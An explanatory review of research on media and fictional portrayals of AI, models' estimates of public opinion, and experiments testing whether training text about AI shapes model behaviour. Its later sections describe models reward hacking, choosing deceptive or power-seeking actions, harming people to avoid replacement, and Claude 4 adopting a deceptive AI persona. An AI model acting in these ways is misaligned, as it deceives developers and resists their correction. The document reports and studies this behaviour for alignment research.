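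However, these outlets cover AI less negatively than other subjects. Piper and Pearman also labelled 4,000 articles that their search had caught but that weren't about AI (some were about Air India). In North America, these had a 41% chance of being negative. Once they adjusted for tone, North America's lead in cautionary lessons about AI shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. So a model could learn from these articles that American journalism is generally gloomy, rather than that Americans particularly dislike AI. However, language models did the labelling, and if they favour AI, they may have labelled the AI stories too positively.

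Other counts show more positive coverage. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, of which 18.3% were positive and 5.1% negative. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, a report for the media-measurement firm CARMA, analysed 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 and found that 47% were positive and 28% negative. Coverage was less favourable than the year before, when 57% was positive and 13% negative.

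*AI as We Describe It* examined 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. Their tone was also generally positive, and became more so over that period. Posts on TikTok and Reddit varied more in tone than professional writing, but were less likely to mention risks. Coverage of AI in health may be unusually positive, though. In the North American articles that Piper and Pearman studied, health care was among the industries with more positive coverage of AI, while politics had the most negative.

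Media researchers disagree about whether journalists hype AI, partly because they read different outlets. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three leading newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, that found more critical reporting than researchers had assumed. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* calls AI news industry-led and generally positive, citing British research from 2018 in which nearly 60% of articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. *Disappointment or hype?* helps to reconcile the two views, as it found that three prominent American dailies were cautious overall but more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors.

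A training set contains all of this, along with the press releases and product pages that journalists work from. Its news coverage also comes from different decades and press systems. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites an analysis in which New York Times coverage of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that the newspaper's coverage had become more critical by 2016 and that Chinese state-aligned media barely mentioned risks.

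### Tone is a poor guide to opinion

If a model treated the share of negative articles as the share of worried people, its estimate from Piper and Pearman's North American articles would be that about a third of the public was worried. In Pew's 2023 and 2024 surveys, just over half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The estimate would therefore be almost 20 points too low, whereas people usually blame the news for making such estimates too high.

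This comparison of articles with people is crude. A story about a chip factory can be positive without showing how anyone feels about AI, and one person can be both enthusiastic and worried, as many in Enock and Margetts' British sample were.

Changes in tone don't track changes in opinion very well either. Sanchis also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries and found that public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30% while coverage was becoming more negative. Coverage of autonomous weapons was overwhelmingly negative, yet more than a third of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with them. (The articles came from 45 countries and territories, so the two halves of the study don't match exactly.)

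Ordinary people's language can be just as misleading as the news. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" with a metaphor. They recruited 12,933 people through Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024 and got 11,790 usable answers. The metaphors ranged from tools and libraries to friends, gods and thieves. The researchers used language models to score how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor made AI seem. The metaphors were generally warm, and their average warmth rose by 41% over the period.

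The share of people who told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI hardly changed between the summers of 2023 and 2024, so a model that learned about the public from such descriptions might wrongly infer that concern was falling. Cheng and colleagues found that people's metaphors and the scores explained only 21% of the variation in their trust in AI and 18% in their willingness to use it. A model has a harder task because its training text mostly represents people who choose to write about AI.

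Fiction is the most likely source of a negative skew, but not all of it portrays AI negatively. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, used software to sort passages from the synopses of 113 films about AI into six classes by vocabulary. The largest class, with 27% of the text the software could classify, was "antagonist", which came mainly from the Terminator films. The next, with 22%, was "support", in which AI helps humans to fight, as in Star Wars. The software grouped passages by words such as "gun", "door" and "run", so the size of the "antagonist" class partly reflects how much of the plots consists of chases. University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* also describes AI characters that serve as tools, supporters and partners.

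People seem to find the familiar stories about AI worrying. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites a British survey about eight common AI narratives, most of which produced more concern than excitement. But a Terminator synopsis doesn't include the share of adults who are worried, so a model would have to infer the audience's opinion from the plot.

Training data contains enough text about AI to matter. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to screen their training data for general discussion of AI and for hostile non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. These figures measure only quantity, while the content analyses of news and film describe tone but not how much each document counts in training. Measuring the skew properly would require sampling a real training set and separating the attitudes its documents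 express from those they only report.

### Models trained on one outlet's news

An older experiment, on COVID-19 rather than AI, shows that news can change what a model predicts about public opinion. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) started with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They trained copies of it, each on one week of coronavirus news from a single outlet: CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio (NPR). They then compared each copy's predictions with the answers of people who had named that outlet as their main news source in Pew surveys from March, April and June 2020.

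They turned the survey questions into sentences with a gap. One sentence described the closure of most businesses as something that was either "necessary" or "unnecessary" to deal with the outbreak. The score for each answer was

score = (probability of the word after training on the outlet) / (probability of the word in the original BERT).

The original BERT gave "necessary" a probability of 0.188. If training on a week of one outlet's news had doubled that to 0.376, the score would have been 2. Chu and colleagues added up the probabilities of synonyms such as "required", so that a model's score wouldn't be lower just because it gave more probability to a different word with the same meaning.

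The scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the shares of people who gave each answer. The correlation was 0.27 for the original BERT, without the training on news, and 0.24 for a much simpler model of word sequences trained on the same news. The scores still helped to predict the answers after Chu and colleagues allowed for each audience's age, education, race and gender. Taking into account how closely each audience was following the news also improved the predictions, raising the share of variation explained from 27% to 33%.

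This is good evidence that news text contains information about what its audience thinks, and that a model can learn it. That holds whether Fox News persuades its viewers or attracts people who already agree with it. But the overall correlation combines four audiences and many questions, so it could partly reflect answers that were popular with everyone. A stricter test of whether the choice of outlet matters would be to check that the copy trained on Fox News predicts CNN's audience less well than the copy trained on CNN does.

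There are two other reasons to be cautious about applying the result to AI. A week of news from one outlet is a concentrated dose, whereas that outlet is only a tiny part of pretraining data. The size of the effect also depended on how it was measured, since the correlation for the same models fell from 0.46 to 0.19 without the synonyms.

The experiment also suggests a problem with deleting news to make a model less biased. If news helps a model predict opinion, removing it might make the model less accurate, even if the news is gloomy.

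### Favouring AI is different from expecting the public to

Trabelsi and colleagues tested whether models favour AI in their advice and estimates. They gave 11 assistants 100 requests, each for five recommendations on investments, fields of study, careers or start-ups, without mentioning AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place (average rank 1.23). It was in nearly every list about fields of study and start-ups, but in only 41% of those about investments. Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because there is no correct number of times to recommend AI. The requests asked for the best or most promising options at the moment, which may have encouraged fashionable answers.

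Salaries allow a fairer test because US government records give the real figures. The models overestimated the pay for AI jobs by 11%, compared with 3.5% for similar jobs outside AI. Trabelsi and colleagues then swapped only the job titles and found that an AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. AI jobs really did pay 2.7% more than the matched jobs, so the excess was

1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.073,

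or about 7%.

A general bias towards technology might explain the salary estimates, so the researchers also had the models estimate how many degrees and other credentials university programmes awarded. Relative to the real numbers, the estimates for AI programmes were 28% higher than those for similar computing programmes. The gap was 15% among programmes for which the models had the previous year's figure. Some of the 28% may therefore come from how models guess when they have little information, but all 11 models' estimates were skewed towards AI in both the salary and the degree tests.

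None of these tasks involved estimating public opinion. A model that expects AI to transform the economy could recommend a career in AI and also expect most people to be afraid of losing their jobs. Believing that AI is powerful could therefore make a model's advice more favourable to AI while also leading it to predict more public fear.

The bias would make a model predict a public friendlier to AI only if the model projected its own preferences onto other people. Choi, Hong and Kim found this false consensus effect in popular models, but not specifically for opinions about AI. A test could measure three things in the same models: how much each one overestimates AI salaries, how favourable its own answers to survey questions about AI are, and how favourable it predicts the public's answers will be. If the models with the most favourable answers of their own also overestimated public support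 the most, projection would be a plausible explanation. Eleven models would give only a rough answer, particularly as many of them were trained on similar data.

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several sources for the bias, including enthusiastic text about AI, instructions that tell a model it is an AI assistant, and training that rewards agreeable answers. Their experiments can't separate the effects of these sources because all 11 models had gone through post-training.

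### Five possible causes

The same difficulty applies to errors about the public. At least five causes are plausible, and they predict different patterns.

| Possible cause | Likely error about the public | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Gloomy news and fiction | Too worried | The error exists before post-training and shrinks without this text |
| Marketing and technical text | Too favourable | The error exists before post-training and shrinks without this text |
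| Outdated text | Matches an older poll | The error is largest where opinion has moved most |
| Post-training towards agreeable answers | Probably too favourable | The error appears or grows during post-training |
| Stereotyped personas | Varies by group | The error appears in role-play but not in direct estimates |

If a model was trained on text from 2023 or later, outdated text can explain little of its error on Pew's national figures, but it could explain errors about age groups, whose views have shifted. Gallup (2026) also reports that Americans became less favourable towards AI this year after two years of improving attitudes, with the largest change among young adults. A model whose training text ended in 2025 could easily overestimate how favourably young people now answer Gallup's questions. Asking it separately about 2023 and 2026 would show whether it gives the old results accurately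 or is wrong about both years.

Post-training can change the opinions a model gives. Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of models tuned on human feedback were further from the US public's than those of base models, and they mention that early Anthropic models gave answers denying that AI was an existential threat. But these were the models' own opinions, not their estimates of the public's, and training a model to be agreeable won't necessarily make those estimates more optimistic. If a user is clearly anxious about AI, the agreeable reply may be that most people feel the same way. Researchers could test this by having an enthusiastic user and a worried user ask for the same estimate of public opinion.

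The simulated Europeans who were too negative about workplace AI and the American digital twins who barely reacted to a hiring algorithm both came from role-play, so stereotyped personas could explain either result. Negative news could also explain the European result. The models were nearly right about general views of AI and too negative mainly about employers' uses of it, and coverage of AI at work can be much more negative than coverage of AI in general. In Sanchis's analysis, 52% of the articles linking chief executives to layoffs were negative and 18% were positive. But layoffs are different from shift planning or safety monitoring, and a model could make the same error by assuming that workers distrust their bosses.

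### An experiment to separate them

The clearest test would put the same poll questions to four versions of one model. Two would be trained on the full text and two on the same text without AI news and fiction. One version in each pair would stop after pretraining, and the other two versions would get the same post-training. The table uses invented numbers to show errors, in percentage points, in the predicted share of people who are mainly concerned about AI. A positive number means the model overestimates concern.

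| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +12 | +2 |
| Without AI news and fiction | +3 | −7 |

In this example, the news and fiction add 9 points of concern and post-training removes 10. Someone who tested only the finished model trained on the full text would find an error of 2 points and might conclude that neither had any effect. The 3 points that remain in the bottom-left cell would need another explanation, such as old polls or a general belief that people dislike new technology.

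Tice and colleagues have already built the necessary pair of training sets for their work on how models behave. They removed the flagged documents from one set and replaced them with repeated samples of the remaining text, so that both sets contained 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Without the replacement, any difference between the models could have come from one being trained on less text.

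Their filter would need some changes for this purpose. It removes nearly everything about AI, which would include marketing, technical text and news reports of polls. A model trained without any polls about AI might give a worse estimate simply because it lacked that information, and researchers would wrongly attribute the error to the missing attitudes. They could keep the poll reports in both training sets, or remove them from both, and then remove news, fiction and marketing one at a time. They should also test the models on a few unrelated subjects, such as gun control. If the filtered model's errors changed just as much there, the filtering would have affected its forecasts in general, not only those about AI.

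Each version should both estimate the public's answers directly and answer as a range of described people, because only the second method would reveal stereotyped personas. Models that haven't gone through post-training are bad at following instructions, so the direct question might have to be an unfinished news report about a survey, with the model filling in the percentage. The post-trained models would need the same format, or an effect of the wording could be mistaken for an effect of post-training.

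It would also take a lot of questions. Suppose that removing the news changes a model's error by 5 points on average, but that the change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 50 separate questions, the standard error of the average change would be

15 / √50 ≈ 2.1 points,

which is just small enough to detect the effect. With ten questions it would be 4.7 points, and the effect would be hard to tell from chance.

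Correcting errors in a model's forecasts would be easier than finding their cause. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of how researchers measure models' opinions and traits, reports that better prompts, calibration and further training can bring a model's distribution of answers close to a human group's. But training on real survey answers could correct an error whatever its cause, so a successful correction wouldn't show whether news, fiction or post-training caused it.

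## Whether text about AI changes how models behave

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that a model may copy the badly behaved AIs described in its training data, whatever it predicts about the public. Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against what developers and users want, such as deceiving them or resisting correction. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote about this possibility in March 2025 under the name TurnTrout. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) argues that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about the bad goals of powerful models makes it more likely to adopt such goals.

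The most direct evidence at the time was a preliminary experiment at Anthropic. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Claude on documents about *reward hacking*, or getting a high score on a task by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The documents discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no demonstrations of it. One set described Claude as reward hacking constantly, and another described it as never doing so. Claude reward hacked more after training on the first set.

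Several people who replied to TurnTrout's post accepted that the effect could exist but doubted that it mattered much. One of them, Raemon, expected much more capable AIs to discover for themselves that deception is useful, whatever their training text contained. TurnTrout answered that the hypothesis isn't about what a model knows, since a model that knows about deception could still deceive less if it hadn't repeatedly read that AIs are deceivers.

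Researchers identified the training documents that most influenced a model's statement that it would prefer to keep running. The most influential was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but Bronson Schoen pointed out that the second was a story about an exhausted man facing a snake. Models also learn about self-preservation from stories about people, so removing the stories about AI might not remove the behaviour.

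Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agreed with Turner's claims but worried that others would use them to tell AI's critics to keep quiet. Turner added a note saying that developers should change how they train AI and that people should keep discussing the risks. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* later argued that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude, for example, behaves much more like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be than like the Terminator. In the reward-hacking experiment, even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

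Turner himself called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in an interview for Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The misbehaviour that researchers find in models often resembles what people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused it, but they may also have been right, or researchers may be looking mainly for the behaviour they already expect. At least one case in a commercial model is suggestive. During training, Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, and the company had to take extra measures to stop it.

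### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is small by current standards. The models differed in what they read about AI:

- ordinary web text, with its usual discussion of AI;
- the same text after a filter had removed most of that discussion;
- ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AIs behave badly;
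- ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AIs behave well.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text and took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film synopses. Each one describes an AI facing a difficult choice and explains why the AI acted as it did.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions. Each put the model in a situation where it could, for example, deceive its developers or gain power, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The score is the share of questions on which the model picked the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt, including both orders of the options. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. No documents covered the remaining 1,503, which came instead from a textbook on AI safety.

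The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training. Every prompt identified the model as an AI. "Late" means the model was trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of its training before post-training.

| Text about AI | Covered questions, before | Other questions, before | Covered questions, after | Other questions, after |
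|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Badly behaved AIs added late | 67 | 60 | 47 | 41 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Well-behaved AIs added late | 6 | 4 | 20 | 20 |

The comparison between ordinary and filtered text is the most relevant to Turner's hypothesis, because it concerns text that commercial models are trained on. Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the covered questions and 18 on the others. After post-training, the difference was smaller, ranging from 4 to 13 points across the four versions of the opening instructions that Tice and colleagues tried.

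The ordinary model's 45% is less alarming than it sounds. With only two options, a model that guessed every time would make misaligned choices half the time. One that guessed on 90% of the questions and chose the aligned action on the rest would score

0.9 × 50% = 45%.

So the ordinary model may have had little consistent tendency in either direction. But guessing doesn't explain the filtered model's result, because more guessing would have moved its score towards 50%, and it fell to 31%. It's still hard to say which text was responsible, since the filter removed neutral technical writing as well as text portraying AI as a villain.

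When Tice and colleagues spread documents about badly behaved AIs throughout training, the rate rose by only 6 points on the covered questions and not at all on the others. Adding the documents late had a much larger effect, although the model then trained on only about a tenth as many. Concentrating them even later, in a final stage of a billion tokens that was half synthetic documents, raised the rates to 74% and 68%.

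Post-training removed most of this effect. The late documents had added 22 points on the covered questions, of which 6 remained. On the other questions, about 3 points remained, which is roughly the size of the random error, though as much as 9 remained with different opening instructions. Unexpectedly, the model trained on such documents throughout made misaligned choices 27% of the time after post-training, compared with 41% for the ordinary model, so the documents about badly behaved AIs appeared to have improved its behavior.

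Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with early experience of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But this model's rate had dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, when it was still training on the same kind of documents, and they have no good explanation for that. Each version of the experiment had only one training run, at a cost of about $35,000, so some differences may be luck.

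The benefit from documents about well-behaved AIs was much larger and more consistent. Even after post-training, the model given them throughout training made misaligned choices 12% of the time, 29 percentage points less than the ordinary model. It did almost as well on questions the documents didn't cover, so it hadn't just memorised the answers.

The documents were still a lot like the test, since both were about AIs making high-stakes choices. Tice and colleagues rewrote classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kind and reliable AI companion, but these stories, which were less like the test, had far less effect than the targeted documents. They think fiction may contain too little information about AI for its length, or that a small model can't apply the lesson of a gentle story to a high-stakes decision. Either explanation would also be a reason to doubt that ordinary novels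 and films about bad AIs have a strong effect.

Better post-training might also make the documents less necessary. OLMo 3 7B, a public model of similar size, made misaligned choices on 14% of the covered questions. Its developers can't have used the documents, because Tice and colleagues used larger OLMo 3 models to write some of them. This shows that a model can score well without training on these documents about well-behaved AIs, although the comparison isn't controlled, because OLMo 3 differs in other ways too.

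The models' tendencies after post-training seemed fairly stable under harmless further training. Tice and colleagues trained the models on another 700 million or so tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, and their rates barely changed. (The group's earlier account of the project had reported that such training pulled models back towards their rates before post-training.) But after training on examples of bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all the models gave extreme answers on unrelated subjects, and the documents about well-behaved AIs did not reliably prevent this.

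### The same documents in a larger model

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026), Tomek Korbak and eight colleagues trained a more capable model on some of the same documents. The model was the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and had finished pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither.

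All three copies then went through the same reasoning training, which used examples and rewards to improve their answers in mathematics, coding and related subjects. Korbak and colleagues left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide or exaggerate the effect of the documents. Then they ran three groups of tests, each less similar to the documents than the one before.

On the multiple-choice questions from the original experiment, the copy given text about well-behaved AIs chose the aligned action most often and the copy given text about badly behaved AIs chose it least often, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, especially on the textbook questions. All three copies chose the aligned action more often than the small models had.

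The expected order mostly disappeared in the chat tests, which included tests of deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT use, compliance with OpenAI's rules, and concern for people's long-term welfare. On all but two of the tests, the copies given documents about good AIs scored about the same as those given documents about bad AIs. The documents about good AIs led to better behaviour on one of the exceptions, and the documents about bad AIs did on the other.

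Both of these copies also did at least as well on every chat test as the copy trained on neither set. If models simply imitated the AIs described in their training documents, the documents about bad AIs should have lowered the scores. Korbak and colleagues suggest that either set might make AI misbehaviour a more prominent topic for the model, which could help it learn good behaviour from later rewards. Tice and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their own odd result, and both explanations are still only hypotheses.

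The third group consisted of *agentic* tests, in which a model carries out a task through a series of actions. Some gave the model a chance to break rules secretly, and others set coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly. The copy that had read about well-behaved AIs did best on two of the tests and worst on another.

### Why the two experiments differ

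The results contradict each other less than they seem to. The documents moved the models in the same direction on the one test both teams used. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for realistic agentic tests, so they didn't run any, and the effect might have disappeared there too. Their experiment is good evidence that the documents change which answer a small model picks on a multiple-choice test, but weak evidence about what a capable model would do during a long task.

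The amount of text probably isn't the main explanation. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, which is not far below the 500 million that Tice and colleagues used in midtraining, and their small models changed dramatically afterward. But a larger model may need more text, as OpenAI mentions.

Timing could explain part of the difference. In the small models, the benefit of documents about well-behaved AIs lasted better when the models were trained on them throughout (12% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 20% when the documents came late). OpenAI added them only after pretraining. But documents about badly behaved AIs had a more lasting effect when they came late, so earlier text does not always have the more lasting effect.

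Reasoning seems a more likely explanation. OpenAI's model reasoned before it answered or acted, while the small models chose an option directly. A model that works through the consequences of an action may depend less on its first association with the word "AI". OpenAI's model also had reward training, which the small models did not, and this training improved the scores on nearly all the chat tests by more than the documents changed them.

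A better-behaved model also has less room to improve. If documents raise the share of aligned choices from 55% to 91%, the effect is obvious, but a model that already makes the aligned choice 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. This limit can't be the full explanation, since there was plenty of room for documents about badly behaved AIs to make behavior worse, and they generally didn't.

OpenAI also had no version of its model trained without the internet's ordinary discussion of AI, which includes both enthusiasm and warnings. The experiment therefore shows that adding more documents of one type had little effect on realistic behaviour, but it leaves open whether removing the original discussion would have changed that behaviour.

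### Later experiments

Anthropic got much better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used agentic scenarios in which a model could harm someone to reach its goal or avoid replacement. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The researchers think the model had learned good behaviour as part of the Claude character, and without that character it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, most likely through science fiction.

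They tried to change those expectations with stories about AIs that act according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Even 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about the situations in the tests. A larger collection, which also included documents about the constitution itself, cut the rate of misbehaviour in one scenario from 65% to 19%. This suggests that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but it doesn't confirm that science fiction had caused the problem, because the stories could also reduce misbehaviour that had another cause.

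Kutasov and colleagues also found that the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards. OpenAI used different rewards, which could explain why its result seems to conflict with this one. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Anthropic's documents also described a whole character and the reasons behind its choices, and perhaps that carries over to new situations better than thousands of accounts of particular choices.

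Documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different descriptions of how they should behave, then on identical examples, and the models learned different values.

That influence can be very fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one version of a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about AIs that follow a charter with rules for sharing work fairly, and another on documents about AIs that always maximise profit. They then trained both versions on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

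When the charter and profit later pointed to different crews, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one that had read about profit chose the profitable crew 92% of the time. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. Its answers still showed knowledge of the charter's rules and still stated a preference for rules over profit. This matters for any stated expectation, because a model can keep giving the same answer about what an AI should do after its own choices have changed.

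Baines and colleagues also found some evidence that reward training explains OpenAI's result. In a smaller model, reading about the charter made charter-following choices 34 points more common when the later training used examples, but only 8 points more common when it used rewards and the model didn't write out its reasoning. When it did write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

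Members of Tice's team later worked with OpenAI's Korbak on *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents in which the word marked a special setting where AIs may misbehave. They then trained the model to give risky advice, with the word present in every conversation, aiming to teach it that such behaviour belongs only in that setting.

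It partly worked. Without the word, the model gave misaligned responses 17% of the time on tests unlike its training on risky advice, compared with 41% for a model that had the same training but hadn't read the documents. But this result came from a model with 120 billion parameters and did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion. Size alone can't explain that pattern, and O'Brien and colleagues attribute it to sensitivity to the training settings. Simply instructing the model during training to give harmful advice worked at least as well.

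These experiments are good evidence that text about AI can affect how models behave, but the effect of a particular text on a particular model remains hard to predict. AI Futures Project seems to have been right that later training usually matters more than pretraining. But the filtering experiment and Anthropic's results suggest that pretraining can still matter where later training gives the model little guidance.

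### Text about AIs and text about people

None of this shows that misjudging public opinion makes a model behave badly. The synthetic documents in the Tice and OpenAI experiments mainly describe what AIs do and why, and neither team measured the models' estimates of public opinion about AI.

The ordinary text that Tice and colleagues filtered out is more mixed, covering people's reactions to AI as well as the behaviour of AIs. One removed document, for example, reports on a public meeting about military uses of AI and lists comments from the audience. The filtered model may therefore have expected AIs to behave differently and people to feel differently about them. A change in how much public hostility it expected could explain its better score, but imitation of the AIs in the text is a simpler explanation, and the synthetic documents provide direct evidence that descriptions of AIs can be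 enough to change a model's behaviour.

Tice and colleagues have released their models, so it would be fairly easy to look for a connection by having each one complete a sentence about the share of adults who are worried about AI. Before post-training, the model trained throughout on text about badly behaved AIs and the one trained throughout on text about well-behaved AIs differed by 42 points in their rates of misaligned choices on the covered questions. If these two models gave the same estimate of public worry, that estimate couldn't explain the gap. The cause would still be unclear if their estimates differed, since the training text could have changed the estimates and the choices separately. Testing whether the estimates affect the choices would require changing what a model predicts about people without changing what it predicts about AIs.

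## Whether models act on what they expect of people

A model that expects people to dislike AI could respond in several ways, so a test has to define the behaviour it measures. *Cooperative behaviour* means accepting a risk that depends on what someone else does, for a result that could benefit both sides. Examples are sending money the other person may keep, sharing information they could misuse, and deferring to their judgement in a disagreement. *Defensive behaviour* means giving up some of that benefit to reduce the risk, by withholding money or information, hedging, or paying for protection against betrayal.

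Researchers can measure each of these behaviours numerically, such as by the share of money sent, the share of useful facts disclosed, or the price a model will pay for a guarantee. Hedging is harder to score because a cautious answer is sometimes accurate, so researchers should count only qualifications that the facts don't justify. Deferring is also ambiguous, since a model might defer because it trusts someone's judgement or because it expects trouble if it doesn't. The amount of money a model sends is easier to interpret, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from trust games.

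### Expecting to be repaid

Suppose a model starts with $10 and sends $6 to a partner. The experimenter triples this to $18, and the partner returns half. The model ends up with $13 (the $4 it kept plus $9), and the partner has $9. If the partner had returned nothing, the model would have only $4. In general, a model that sends x dollars to a partner who returns a fraction r of the tripled amount ends up with

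10 − x + 3xr = 10 + x(3r − 1).

Sending money is therefore profitable only if the partner returns more than a third. In experiments with people, the average share returned is 0.372, so each dollar sent brings back about $1.12. A purely self-interested player who was only slightly more pessimistic about partners would keep everything.

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measured how much money 20 models expect recipients to return in an exchange. Each model saw five past exchanges and predicted what fraction the next recipient would give back. The researchers used its prediction to generate five new exchanges, showed it those in a fresh prompt, and repeated this 30 times. Little information carries over from one round to the next, so the original examples soon stop affecting the predictions, which settle around what the model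 expects in general. The predictions settled in the same place whether the original examples showed recipients returning a tenth of the money or nine-tenths.

GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to what people actually return. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.130. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected people to return less than they do. (GPT-4.1 is also the model behind the American digital twins, which thought other people fairer than real respondents did, so an accurate forecast can coexist with rosy role-play.)

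Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the recipient. Its general expectation of recipients predicted how much it returned with a typical error of 0.119, compared with 0.127 for a prediction based on human behaviour and 0.161 for one that treated every fraction as equally likely. The model's behaviour as a recipient was therefore at least compatible with what it expected of recipients. But a recipient takes no risk, so this doesn't show whether the model would stake money on its forecast.

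When the researchers described the sender, GPT-4.1's average forecast ranged from 0.298 to 0.447 depending on who it was. At the bottom of that range a sender gets back 89 cents per dollar, and at the top $1.34. Most of the variation came from how warm the sender seemed. Yan and colleagues first collected forecasts for four invented senders and fitted the equation

r = 0.184 + 0.161W + 0.017C + 0.086WC,

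where W is warmth and C is competence, both from 0 to 1. They then had GPT-4.1 rate a list of real people and occupations on both traits. It gave Elon Musk 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, which leads to a predicted return of 0.30, and Mahatma Gandhi 0.95 and 0.90, which leads to 0.43. The equation accounted for 81% of the variation in the model's forecasts for the whole list.

These are forecasts of how other people will treat the person described, which suggests how public attitudes to AI could affect a model's choices. If a model expected the public to see AIs as competent but cold, the equation would give a return of about 0.20, or 60 cents per dollar, so the model would expect to lose money by sending it as an AI. One of the senders in the experiment was described only as "an AI", so the method already suits the question, but it would need a second stage in which the model decides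 how much to send.

### What makes a model trust a particular person

In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) ran 43,200 simulated decisions with five models, three from OpenAI and two from Google. They also gave 1,000 people the same kinds of decision. The five scenarios ranged from rating a senior manager to leaving children with a babysitter. Each described a person whose competence, benevolence and integrity varied, as did their age, gender and religion. The table shows how strongly trust correlated with competence, benevolence and integrity, in that order.

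| Decision | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a manager | 0.64 / 0.35 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.53 / 0.73 |
| Hours with a babysitter | 0.83 / 0.51 / 0.80 | 0.48 / 0.37 / 0.43 |
| Days with a trip guide | 0.52 / 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.42 / 0.45 |
| Size of a loan | 0.61 / 0.13 / 0.40 | 0.18 / 0.01 / 0.11 |
| Size of a donation | 0.27 / 0.21 / 0.27 | 0.02 / −0.05 / 0.02 |

People's ratings of the manager followed the three traits closely, but their loans and donations hardly did. GPT-5 was more consistent, and its loans depended heavily on the applicant's competence. The models rated the traits and made the decision in the same conversation, which may have made them look more consistent than they are.

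Competence and integrity mattered most overall. In the loan scenario, most models lent slightly less to kinder applicants once the other two traits were taken into account. This can be consistent with GPT-4.1's emphasis on warmth, because Yan and colleagues asked how others would treat a person, while Lerman and Dover asked whether to rely on one. It makes sense to expect people to repay someone kind and still prefer to lend to someone competent.

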